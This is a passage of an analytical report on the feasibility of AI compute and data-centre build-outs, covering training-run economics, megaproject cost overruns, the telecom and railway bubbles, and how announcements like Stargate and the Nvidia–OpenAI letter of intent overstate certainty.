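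Suppose the growth rates for compute and algorithms each have a standard error of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the combined three-year total is 3 × 0.1 × √2 = 0.42 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2.7. If the errors always move together, it is 0.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4. The central estimate is the same in both cases, but large misses in either direction are more likely in the second.

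The more detailed forecasts partly account for this. Dean lowers his forecast for production growth because more efficient chips are harder to make. In its 2024 simulations, Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production, because it expected companies investing heavily in one to invest in the other too. Aschenbrenner gives a wide range but doesn't model how his sources of growth affect each other.

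### When training runs stop getting longer

Part of the past growth came from longer runs. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models had risen about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. A developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. If these improve at a combined continuous rate g, a run of length T that ends on a fixed date yields effective compute proportional to:

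T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when the run length T equals 1/g, where g is the combined rate of progress in algorithms and hardware. Epoch AI's median estimates are that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware by 1.35, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If the trend continued, runs would reach that limit around May 2027. They may have stopped lengthening already, since *AI in 2030* mentions reports that leading runs have settled at around two months. Without the factor of 1.4 a year from longer runs, compute growth of 5 times a year would drop to 3.6 times.

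Developers can make up the difference by using more chips, including chips spread across several sites, but those chips need power. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, written with the electricity research institute EPRI, projects that the largest runs will draw 4–16 GW by 2030. The high end allows for developers building larger clusters to compensate for shorter runs. The paper does not model whether anyone could supply that much power.

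The 2024 power calculation assumed that runs would become three times as long. If they stay the same length, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 17 GW instead of 6 GW. Epoch AI expected the largest company to have 8 GW available, enough for a run of about 10^29 FLOP at that length.

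## The case for caution from earlier build-outs

Sceptics of large compute projections argue that the record of similar completed projects is a better guide to a giant project's outcome than its own plan, and that this record is poor.

In *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (October 2026), the technology-policy scholar Mark MacCarthy applies the argument to AI. He accepts that data centres are scarce today and that people use AI far more than they used to. (Google's token count rose about 330-fold in the two years to May 2026.) But he expects companies to build more data centres than customers will pay for, as happened with railways and internet cables, and he thinks the resulting contraction will damage the whole economy.

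All of this could happen even if AI doesn't disappoint. Writing in *AI*, the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) says Wall Street mainly doubts whether revenue will arrive as soon as borrowers assumed, rather than whether AI works. Dozens of the companies that laid the internet's cables went bankrupt even though the internet worked.

Timing is the weak part of MacCarthy's case. He cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of 56 GW of demand against 51 GW of new supply in 2027, and 86 GW against 68 GW in 2028, so the shortage would get worse for two years. But the 2028 gap would close if demand were 21% below the estimate, and the telecom forecasters of the 1990s missed by far more.

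### Megaprojects and IT projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has gathered budgets and outcomes for more than 16,000 of them. By his count 91.5% go over budget, over schedule or both, and fewer than 1% also deliver the promised benefits, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*

For IT projects, at least, serious cost overruns are concentrated in a minority. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, and underruns were about as common as overruns. On average, though, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, because a few had enormous overruns.

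The large overruns follow a power law, in which the chance that a project costs more than x times its estimate falls in proportion to x^(−α). A smaller α means a fatter tail, and if α is 1 or less the distribution has no finite mean. The 2022 estimate is equivalent to an α of 1.3. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026), which compares more project types, puts α for IT at or below 1, the worst of 23 types. Averages from such data are unstable, including the mean overrun of only 27% that *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found in a sample of 1,471 projects.

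It is doubtful how much of that tail applies to a $30 billion site. The most extreme case in the 2022 data was a workflow project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. A company can absorb a 280-fold overrun on a job that small, but the owners of a data centre would run out of money or cancel. The median budget in the data was $0.7 million. Private projects also stayed closer to their estimates than public ones, costing 1.4 times the estimate on average, compared with 2.1 times for public projects.

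Other features of the data make the record look better than it was. The 2022 sample leaves out terminated projects, and organisations that keep and share good records probably manage projects better than most. In the wider dataset, Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the final investment decision, when planners know much more than they did at the first announcement.

### Reference-class forecasting

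Flyvbjerg turned this record into a method, reference-class forecasting, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the single most important piece of advice for improving forecasts. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) describes the method as budgeting by comparison with similar completed projects, whereas a conventional budget adds up the parts of the plan.

The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects broad enough to give usable statistics and similar enough to the new project to be relevant. The forecaster then divides each past project's actual cost by its estimate and finds the distribution of these ratios. After deciding what risk of an overrun is acceptable, the forecaster uses the distribution to raise the new budget until the chance of exceeding it falls to that level. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) applies this method to British railways, with the size of the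 increase depending on the risk the planner will accept. The forecaster can later adjust the budget using evidence specific to the new project, but only if that evidence distinguishes the project from the rest of its class.

Suppose a company plans a data centre with 1 GW of IT power for $38 billion, Epoch AI's current figure. The overruns below come from 11,011 projects in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026). The paper's 23 project types don't include data centres, so the forecaster has to choose a similar type.

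| Reference class | Mean actual ÷ estimated cost | Share more than 50% over | Expected cost of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1.01 | 2% | $38 billion |
| Fossil-fuel power stations | 1.18 | 15% | $45 billion |
| Buildings | 1.58 | 28% | $60 billion |
| IT | 1.73 | 18% | $66 billion |
| Nuclear power | 2.20 | 55% | $84 billion |

The method's main weakness is that the choice of class changes the expected cost by tens of billions of dollars. Splitting the project into parts helps. If chips and servers make up two-thirds of the cost and the company buys them at a contract price, the figure for buildings applies only to the remaining $13 billion, and the expected total is about $45 billion.

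A company that wants only a 5% chance of overspending needs a larger reserve. Extending the fitted tail gives a rough figure for the budget it should set:

budget ÷ estimate = 1.5 × (share more than 50% over / 0.05)^(1/α)

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors treat solar, wind, pipelines and electricity transmission as modular, meaning that builders repeat one standard unit. For that group the share is 8.3% and α is 2.63, so the budget should be 1.8 times the estimate, or $69 billion. For all other types of project the share is 18.7% and α is 0.97, which gives a budget of 5.8 times the estimate, or about $220 billion. A board is unlikely to approve that much, so the practical answer for a one-off project with a tail like this is to build in stages and keep the option to stop.

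The same procedure applies to how much capacity opens on time. In *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout*, Ansar, Lezak and Wolf (2026) estimate that the capacity delivered in 2024 was 38–70% of what the industry had expected, depending on the region. Demand needs its own reference class, and sceptics use railways and telecoms.

### Railways and telecoms

In the 1840s, British railway promoters employed "traffic takers" to estimate a line's future business. Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* reproduces an account of one who visited a country town on the day of its fair. He counted the sheep, assumed the same number for every day of the year, and doubled or trebled the result to allow for "development". He concluded that the line would pay 15% from sheep alone.

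During the telecom boom, the US Department of Commerce reported in April 1998 that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Its source was UUNET, a large network operator, as *Growth in the "New Economy"* records. Andrew Odlyzko, then a mathematician at AT&T Labs, found that traffic was only about doubling each year. It had doubled every 100 days only for a short period in 1995 and 1996. Odlyzko (2010) later explained in *off-topic* that UUNET's executives had mostly meant the capacity of their own network.

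Simple arithmetic would have exposed the error in the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. That rate is 16-fold growth a year, or nearly 17 million-fold over the six years to the end of 2000. Odlyzko calculates in *Internet growth* that this would have meant traffic of 1.5 million bits a second, day and night, for each of 500 million users, most of whom had modems about fifty times slower and used them for less than an hour a day. Yet the head of Level 3, a fibre company, told analysts in 2000 that this growth proved supply could not meet demand.

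Carriers also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997 the internet took up only 10% of US long-distance bandwidth and was growing 100% a year. Private data lines had 45% and grew 40% a year, and voice had 45% and grew 10%. Four years at those rates gives:

0.10 × 2^4 + 0.45 × 1.4^4 + 0.45 × 1.1^4 ≈ 4.0

Odlyzko's figure for actual demand growth by the end of 2001 is also about fourfold. Over the same period, carriers laid 5 times as many fibre-miles, and better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Using the mythical 16-fold rate in the first term gives demand growth of more than 6,500-fold, so anyone who believed it would have thought the carriers were building too little.

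US telecom companies' capital spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion by 2002, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). By then, more than 60 telecom companies had gone bankrupt, Communications of the ACM reported. After the crash, traffic used 5–15% of the backbone's capacity, according to one estimate in Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. Part of that slack was normal, because data customers pay for spare capacity to get quick responses.

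Some of the surplus fibre later carried the modern internet, as optimists often point out. But Odlyzko's impression in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (2023) is that carriers never used much of the fibre from around 2000, because better fibre came on the market. In at least some cases, they pulled the new fibre through empty conduits left over from the boom.

The economist Christiaan Hogendorn disputes how wasteful the building was. Carriers swapped routes and leased them to one another, so several could count the same cable. In *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, he found signs of excess when he included those shared miles, but not when he counted only the miles each carrier owned. His result is about the number of route miles built, so it is compatible with Odlyzko's finding that fibre capacity far exceeded demand.

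Size comparisons usually use investment as a share of US GDP. Parekh gives peaks of 0.5% for electrification, 1.1% for the internet and telecoms, 2.2% for railroads and 3.6% for AI. The telecom figure is close to what Marciniak's $121 billion implies. The AI figure is far above Epoch AI's 1.4% for the first quarter of 2026, so whether AI ranks above the railroads depends on what one counts. A higher share means a worse recession if the spending stops, but it doesn't make a stop more likely.

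### Public supercomputers

Government supercomputers are technically similar to AI training clusters, and their buyers announce dates, speeds and prices in advance. In April 2015 the US Department of Energy announced Aurora, a $200 million machine for Argonne National Laboratory. Intel was to deliver it in 2018 with a peak speed of 180 petaflops, or 1.8 × 10^17 operations a second. Intel then abandoned the processor that the design was based on. The department changed the order to an exascale machine (10^18 operations a second), due in 2021 for about $500 million. Intel's next chips were also late, and engineers finished installing the hardware in June 2023. Aurora passed one exaflop in a benchmark test in May 2024 and opened to researchers generally in January 2025.

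Aurora was more than six years late and cost 2.5 times the original price. Its peak speed is about 2 exaflops, eleven times the original specification, so each unit of computing power cost less than a quarter of the 2015 price. The plan's schedule forecast was badly wrong, but its cost forecast is hard to judge because the department ended up buying a different machine.

The department bought Summit for Oak Ridge National Laboratory under the same programme. It arrived in 2018 with a peak of 200 petaflops, roughly as planned. It used IBM processors and Nvidia GPUs that were ready in time.

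The wider exascale roadmap slipped too. The fastest machine on the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by a standard test, passed one teraflop in 1997 and one petaflop in 2008, a thousandfold gain in eleven years. At that rate, the fastest machine would have reached an exaflop in 2019, and around 2010 US planners were aiming for 2018. But the trend slowed after holding for more than a decade, and Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, reached an exaflop in 2022, three years later than the extrapolation. In June 2019 the leading machine ran at 149 petaflops, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of 6.7, a score of +0.83 orders of magnitude.

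### Forecasts of electricity use

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that computers and the internet already used about 13% of US electricity, and that half the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. Mills had developed the argument for a group backed by the coal industry. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the inputs one by one and estimated the share at about 3%. The energy analyst Amory Lovins opens *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025) with this episode and warns that AI could lead to a "12-figure overbuild" of data centres and power supply.

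Later work strengthened the sceptics' case for a while. Data centres' electricity use had doubled worldwide between 2000 and 2005, but Koomey found that it grew only about 56% in the next five years. Eric Masanet and colleagues reported in 2020 that data centres' computing output had risen 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose 6%, to about 205 terawatt-hours (TWh). A forecaster who correctly predicted the growth in computing could still have badly overestimated electricity use, because servers became more efficient and operators moved work from small server rooms to large, well-run sites.

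Then the flat trend ended. In 2016 Berkeley Lab projected that US data centres would use 73 TWh in 2020. It later estimated that they had already used 76 TWh in 2018, and that they used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity. Carrying the 73 TWh projection forward to 2023 would have given a figure too low by a factor of 2.4, a score of −0.38. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report projects 325–580 TWh for 2028, and a range that wide is reasonable given the record of earlier projections.

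Past electricity projections don't justify discounting every high number. Huber and Mills were wrong about how much electricity computing used when they wrote, which others could check at the time. The 2016 projection was based on sound measurements and failed because the technology changed.

### How well the comparison fits

AI chips lose their value faster than fibre does. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, made this objection to the railway comparison in Fortune (2026). Epoch AI's price-performance trend implies that a four-year-old chip is worth about a fifth of its original price. This makes a surplus of chips more expensive for its owners, but the surplus should also end sooner than the telecom bust, which lasted most of a decade, because owners can stop replacing old chips. Unused fibre also went out of date, which narrows the contrast. A data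 centre's building and grid connection are the parts that resemble the reusable conduits.

AI computing capacity is scarce today, whereas much of the fibre laid during the telecoms boom sat idle. This is the best reason to think AI differs from telecoms, because rationing and rising prices are direct evidence of demand, unlike the misquoted growth rate cited during that boom. But scarcity at one moment can still mislead. In December 1998, the operators of the Swiss academic network tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States. Traffic rose briefly and then went back to roughly doubling each year, which showed that the congestion had been holding back very little extra demand.

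Building in repeated modules helps companies stay on budget. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors found a mean cost overrun of 12% for modular projects and 54% for the rest. However, they had no independent measure of modularity, and the four project types they classed as modular were the four with the smallest overruns, so the gap partly reflects how they classified the projects. Data centres probably fall in between, because companies repeat the same halls and racks many times but each gigawatt site needs its own power supply and permits. Modularity also increases the risk of a glut, because companies that build on time deliver any surplus capacity on time too.

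Marciniak adds that profitable technology companies are paying for much of the AI build-out, unlike the heavily indebted telecom entrants, although debt now funds a growing share. Rich companies are more likely to survive a surplus, and they can also keep building for longer before lenders stop them.

A broader set of past booms gives a starting estimate of the chance of a bust. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found some 200 booms that needed physical construction, three in four of which ended in a bust. That share depends on what counts as a boom, since people tend to remember the ones that collapsed. Warren and Gildea also find that AI differs from past busts in one respect: its revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. The starting odds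 of a bust are three to one, and revenue that strong would bring them down to even only if it were three times as common in booms that lasted as in those that collapsed.

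## How very large plans are made to look feasible

Most people first see a compute projection in a press release, a headline or a speech. Even when every number in it is correct, the plan can be much less certain than it looks, because the writer or speaker has taken a shortcut by leaving out a step between the number and the conclusion. Most of these shortcuts also have a legitimate use, so finding one doesn't show that a plan will fail.

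### One headline sum

In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank introduced a company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in US data centres. At the White House on the day of the announcement, Donald Trump said the company "will invest $500 billion at least", according to Just Security.

The sum covered four years of spending and involved four equity funders, while the partners were still finalising agreements. It also seems to have included work already under way. Data Center Dynamics reported that the first site was probably Oracle's existing project in Abilene, Texas.

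Adding such parts together treats them as equally certain. Suppose a $500 billion programme consists of $100 billion under contract, $150 billion in letters of intent and $250 billion from partners that nobody has named yet. If the chances that each part arrives are 90%, 50% and 20%, the expected total is:

0.9 × 100 + 0.5 × 150 + 0.2 × 250 = $215 billion

The periods covered may not match either. According to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*, the Stargate pipeline totalled more than $400 billion over three years by September 2025. That total appears to include an Oracle agreement worth more than $300 billion over five years.

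A company can fairly present a large total if it shows who will pay, in which year and on what conditions, as governments do for long building programmes. Without that breakdown, the most useful figure is how much somebody has to pay this year even if they change their mind.

### Letters of intent reported as deals

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in stages as OpenAI deploys at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. OpenAI (2025) expected to finalise the details "in the coming weeks". Bloomberg's headline, *Nvidia, OpenAI Make $100 Billion Deal to Build Data Centers* (2025), omits "intends" and "up to", though the article mentions the letter. Nvidia's shares rose 4% after the announcement.

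In November, Nvidia warned in its quarterly filing that there was "no assurance" of a final agreement on what it called "the OpenAI opportunity" (Newsio, 2025). In December, its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the companies still had no definitive agreement and that Nvidia's sales outlook didn't include one (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*). Two months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters, "It was never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’*). Nvidia eventually invested $30 billion in OpenAI as part of a larger funding round. Huang expected that to be the last such investment because OpenAI planned to go public (Gizmodo, *The $100 Billion OpenAI-Nvidia Deal Is Not Happening*).

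Something similar happened in 2026. In July, Nvidia was reported to be in talks to guarantee $250 billion of debt for an OpenAI site in Ohio (Constantin (2026), *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). By mid-August, the same outlet called this a "promise" that Nvidia had halved (Dina (2026), *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*). Three days later, *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, reported that Nvidia had agreed to "spend" as much as $105 billion.

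The $105 billion is a cap on Nvidia's liability under guaranties for 4.25 GW of capacity, as The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* explains. It is the most Nvidia could have to pay if the guaranties were called on, not an amount it plans to spend, but it is a much firmer obligation than the 2025 letter. In exchange, the form of guaranty that Nvidia (2026) filed requires the site to use only Nvidia's computing hardware for at least 20 years.

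Letters of intent are useful to the companies that sign them because engineers and utilities can start planning before the contract is final. Outsiders need to know what each side would owe if it withdrew. Under the 2025 letter, apparently neither side would have owed anything.

### Widening a project after a slow start

Six months after the White House launch, the Stargate company had "yet to complete a single deal for a data center", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Siegler's *'Stargate' Gazing*. OpenAI then described Stargate in a post as its "overarching AI infrastructure platform". This new definition included OpenAI's partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud company CoreWeave. OpenAI said it now expected to exceed its original commitment.

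Fox Business' *Trump's AI vision takes shape* reported that the 4.5 GW OpenAI had just agreed to develop with Oracle brought Stargate to more than 5 GW of a 10 GW commitment, although SoftBank wasn't financing that capacity. Stargate was therefore more than halfway to its goal under the definition used in July, but had no data-centre deals under the one used in January.

The wider definition is better for forecasting how much compute OpenAI will have, because a chip provides the same compute whoever paid for it, but it is wrong for judging whether SoftBank and the other founding investors can deliver what they announced. Scoring the project on both definitions and reporting both results solves this problem.

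The meaning of "reaching" the goal changed too. In September 2025, OpenAI and its partners promised to reach the target of 10 GW and $500 billion by the end of the year, ahead of schedule. Nobody can build 10 GW in three months, so they must have meant that they would have sites and agreements in place.

### Dollars, gigawatts, chips and homes

OpenAI's written announcement in January 2025 gave a figure of $500 billion but no figure for power. In July the company described the same commitment as "$500 billion into 10 gigawatts". At Epoch AI's current figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, 10 GW would cost $380 billion, so OpenAI could reach the power target while spending $120 billion less than it announced.

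News reports often convert gigawatts into homes. Deccan Chronicle equates a gigawatt with "as many as 750,000 US homes", and Goldman with nearly a million. These figures give neighbours and utilities a rough idea of the load on the grid, but little idea of the computing capacity, which depends on the chips.

Changing the comparison partway through makes fast growth harder to see. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares a 10 MW cluster to 10,000 homes, a 1 GW cluster to the Hoover Dam and a 10 GW cluster to a small or medium US state. Each comparison sounds manageable. If he had used homes throughout, the column would have run from 10,000 homes in 2022 to 100 million in 2030, which is most of the homes in the United States. (To his credit, he gives the 2030 figure as more than 20% of US electricity production, which is just as alarming.)

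Any argument that switches between units is worth redoing in a single unit. The best choice is usually megawatts operating on a stated date, because that excludes capacity that has only been planned or announced.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic graph

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that models would plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph" (*Situational Awareness*). On a logarithmic graph, every tenfold increase has the same height. The step from a $500 million cluster to a $5 billion one is as tall as the step from $100 billion to $1 trillion, although the second costs 200 times as much.

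A straight-line projection therefore leaves out why anyone would pay for the next step. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) says that compute spending can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it. Scaling laws don't predict revenue, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees".

A small change in a trend can move forecast dates by years. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. They assumed that compute would grow as OpenAI projected, which is slower than it grew in the past. Under that assumption, AI systems reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks seven years later than they would if the past trend in task length continued.

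People who trusted the trend lines have still made better predictions than many who didn't. When researchers released MATH, a test of competition mathematics, in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems and forecasters expected slow progress. Within about a year, models solved 50%. In 2024, when the best model scored about 60% on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, Aschenbrenner predicted that models would master it within a generation or two. Dubach counts this prediction as correct in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, citing Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score of 94.3%.

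Extending a trend is reasonable when the forecaster knows what has driven it and has checked that the driver can continue, as Epoch AI tried to do for power, chips and data. Aschenbrenner himself warns that if developers run out of internet data and find no substitute, "we'd plateau".

### Apollo, railways and shares of GDP

Aschenbrenner also argued that investing $1 trillion a year in AI by 2027 "would not be unprecedented". By his figures, the Apollo and Manhattan programmes each peaked at 0.4% of US GDP, while $1 trillion would be about 3%, roughly seven times as much. British railways are a closer precedent, because investment in them between 1841 and 1850 totalled about 40% of one year's GDP, or roughly 4% a year.

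A precedent like this shows that a rich country can afford the spending, but not that anyone will choose to spend the money or will get it back. The US government funded Apollo without needing it to earn revenue. Railroad investors did want a return, and Fortune (2026) counts three booms and busts in US railroad construction between 1869 and 1896.

Estimates of AI's share of GDP range from Epoch AI's 1.4% to Parekh's 3.6%. The investor Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, gives 1.6%, and Earthbound Report's *On AI and the railroads* (2026) gives 2.1%. Estimates for railroads also vary. Fortune puts the peak of US railroad building at nearly 5% of GDP, and Tunguz puts it at 6.0%. Someone can therefore make AI look modest by comparing Epoch AI's 1.4% with Tunguz's 6.0% for railroads, or reckless by comparing Parekh's 3.6% with Parekh's own 2.2% for railroads.

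Epoch AI uses Apollo more carefully, to judge whether the country could afford a project, which is all the comparison can show. It estimated how fast a unified national project could scale up AI training, and found that as early as the end of 2027 the project could match the compute that Epoch AI had considered feasible by the end of the decade. This would take a smaller share of GDP per year than NASA received during Apollo.

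### The exceptional case as proof

In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, its first cluster in Memphis, within months, and other projects have looked slow by comparison since. Siegler noted that the first building at Abilene came online "almost a year after ‘Colossus’".

Colossus shows that a large cluster can be built in months, but it is poor evidence of how long the next site will take. xAI moved into an existing factory, so it didn't have to wait for a new building. The first phase was also smaller than a gigawatt site. It had about 100,000 H100s, which at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each draw 140 MW, about a seventh of a gigawatt.

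People also hear about Colossus because it was fast. As companies build more data centres, the record build time will get shorter even if the typical project never speeds up. A planner who uses the shortest time in Epoch AI's range for gigawatt sites, instead of a typical one, needs a reason to think the new site will resemble the fastest more than the others.

### The staged site visit

On 23 September 2025, OpenAI and Oracle hosted journalists at a half-finished, 800-acre data-centre complex in Abilene. The journalists arrived under police escort, walked through halls holding tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs, and met chief executives and politicians. Goldman, who was there, called it a "carefully crafted media showcase". The hosts announced plans for five more sites the same day.

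The visit to Abilene was evidence of progress, because a hall full of working GPUs is hard to fake. Two months earlier, newspapers had reported that the Stargate company had no completed deals. But the journalists saw only Abilene, and the news was about the other five sites. Altman told them they had seen "just like a small fraction of what this site will eventually be". Even today, the whole Abilene site has 824 MW of IT power, about an eighth of the 7 GW planned as of that September.

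Abilene is also weak evidence of OpenAI's ability to start new projects. According to Siegler, work there began before OpenAI or SoftBank was involved, and Oracle at first expected xAI to be the tenant. The site should therefore raise a forecaster's confidence mainly in other sites that Oracle and the site's developer, Crusoe, are building.

### Rivalry with China

Senator Ted Cruz told the audience at Abilene that "America will beat China in the race for AI". OpenAI had promised in January that Stargate would "secure American leadership in AI". These are reasons to want data centres, but they aren't evidence that builders can get the turbines, permits and customers they need.

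Aschenbrenner argues that the US must not leave AI data centres to Middle Eastern autocrats, and writes: "The power constraint can, must, and will be solved." He supports "can" with evidence about gas supplies and turbines, while "must" is a judgement about national security. Neither the evidence that the constraint can be solved nor the judgement that it must be establishes that it will be.

Rivalry between countries can make a plan more feasible if it leads a government to do something specific, such as approving a power line sooner or guaranteeing a loan. A forecaster can then estimate how many months the measure saves. If nobody can name a measure, the rivalry shouldn't change the forecast. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, objects that treating AI as an arms race makes any restraint on those companies look unpatriotic, but this political objection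 doesn't affect whether the plans are feasible.

### Renaming data centres

In November 2026, local voters backed restrictions on data centres or rejected pro-development proposals in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Two days later, OpenAI published a set of promises to communities and a policy paper about what it now calls "compute campuses", according to Sataua (2026) in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*.

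A spokesperson said the name *campus* "better describes the scale and role of the infrastructure" (TechSpot's *OpenAI's plan to make data centers less hated* (2026)). OpenAI argues that regular hardware upgrades will give skilled workers and local suppliers lasting work. The brand strategist Allen Adamson disagreed with the name, saying that "a campus implies a university, not a warehouse."

The name doesn't make a site easier to build, but OpenAI's promises might. The company says it will pay for the electricity and extra infrastructure its sites need, publish their water and power use, and provide financial assurances that protect other electricity customers if it delays or cancels a project. It also says it won't require officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before negotiating. If those terms appear in contracts that a county can enforce, they address some of the objections and could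 shorten the wait for approval. The jobs claim is also easy to check locally. For example, a county presentation on a planned Stargate site in New Mexico listed 800 permanent jobs and 2,500 construction jobs over three years.

### Why such claims arise

One explanation is optimism bias, which is sincerely expecting one's own project to go better than similar ones have. Planners picture the steps to success and give too little weight to the many ways each step can go wrong. Another is strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters knowingly make a plan look better than they believe it is, because the plan that looks best wins the funding or the permit. Flyvbjerg, whose records of overruns gave sceptics their reference classes, uses both to explain those overruns.

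The third account is that a projection can help bring about what it predicts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's law, which Gordon Moore called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so chipmakers and their investors planned around the same pace.

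Suppose a site needs a lender, a utility and a chip supplier, and each will commit only if it expects the other two to. Two outcomes are then stable, one where all three commit and one where none does. A confident announcement can lead all three to commit without changing any fact about the site. OpenAI's search for Stargate locations, for example, drew more than 300 proposals from 30 states.

Confidence has less effect on physical shortages. In the filing that followed the OpenAI letter, Nvidia described expanding the power supply as a "multiyear process" with regulatory, technical and construction problems. The feedback can also reverse. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) points out that if the expected returns don't arrive in time, the debts and valuations based on them remain.

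The three accounts predict different things, at least in principle.

| | Optimism bias | Strategic misrepresentation | Self-fulfilling expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates | Match the public ones | More cautious than the public ones | Depend on who else is expected to join |
| If a miss carries a penalty | Claims change little | Claims become more cautious | Partners may hesitate to join |
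| After the announcement | Setbacks surprise the planners | Planners revise once they have the money | Suppliers expand and the target gets closer |

Internal forecasts would be the best evidence of what a company expects, but companies seldom release them. Comparing what a company says in different settings is a partial substitute. Huang called Nvidia's 2025 plan with OpenAI the biggest AI infrastructure project in history, while Kress left it out of the sales outlook that investors would hold Nvidia to. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huang had stressed in private that the agreement was nonbinding. Optimism alone therefore doesn't explain how Nvidia presented the plan. But this doesn't show that Nvidia misled anyone, since the companies had called the document a letter of intent from the first day, and a prudent firm leaves unsigned contracts out of its outlook.

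If the third account is right and publicity itself attracts capital and suppliers, widely publicised plans should be completed more often than similar plans that received little publicity. Even that result would be hard to interpret, because companies probably give the most publicity to projects they already expect to succeed.

### Sceptics' shortcuts

Sceptics often compare many years of commitments with one year of revenue, which overstates the gap. AllMind, a news summary service, compares OpenAI's "roughly $20 billion annualized revenue run rate" in 2025 with about $1.4 trillion of planned spending, a ratio of 70 to 1. If the plans cover eight years, the average is $175 billion a year, about nine times that revenue.

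Revenue is also growing. If it grew 50% a year from $20 billion, it would total about $1.5 trillion over the following eight years, but at 30% a year it would total only about $620 billion. Stating the growth rate makes the comparison useful, because people can argue about whether 50% is plausible. The total alone still makes the plan look easier to fund than it is, since OpenAI has other costs and much of the spending comes before the revenue.

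A project can be late without failing, so treating any delay as failure is another shortcut. The Aurora supercomputer was more than six years late, and researchers now use it. In July 2025 Siegler concluded that Stargate "still only exists in name, it seems". That was a fair description of the joint venture, but the same article reported that the first building at Abilene had just come online. Delay matters most when chips are losing value in storage or when a lender can withdraw after a deadline. Otherwise, the useful facts are how many months late the project is and whether the delay is growing.

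Gizmodo wrote that the Nvidia–OpenAI announcement had set off "fears of a growing AI bubble", without saying what would confirm or dispel them. People who call AI spending a bubble will feel vindicated if it falls, but can say the bubble is still growing if it rises. A testable prediction needs a quantity, a size of change and a date. For example, US telecom companies' capital spending fell by about 60% in the two years after its 2000 peak, so a sceptic could predict that the hyperscalers' spending will fall by at least half before the end of 2029.

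Builders can be just as vague. When a reporter at Abilene asked Altman about a bubble, he said he expected "booms and busts" but was confident "over the arc that we have to plan over". He didn't say when a bust might come or how long the arc was, so his answer is consistent with either a crash or a decade of growth.

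## Forecasts of training compute and training cost against outcomes

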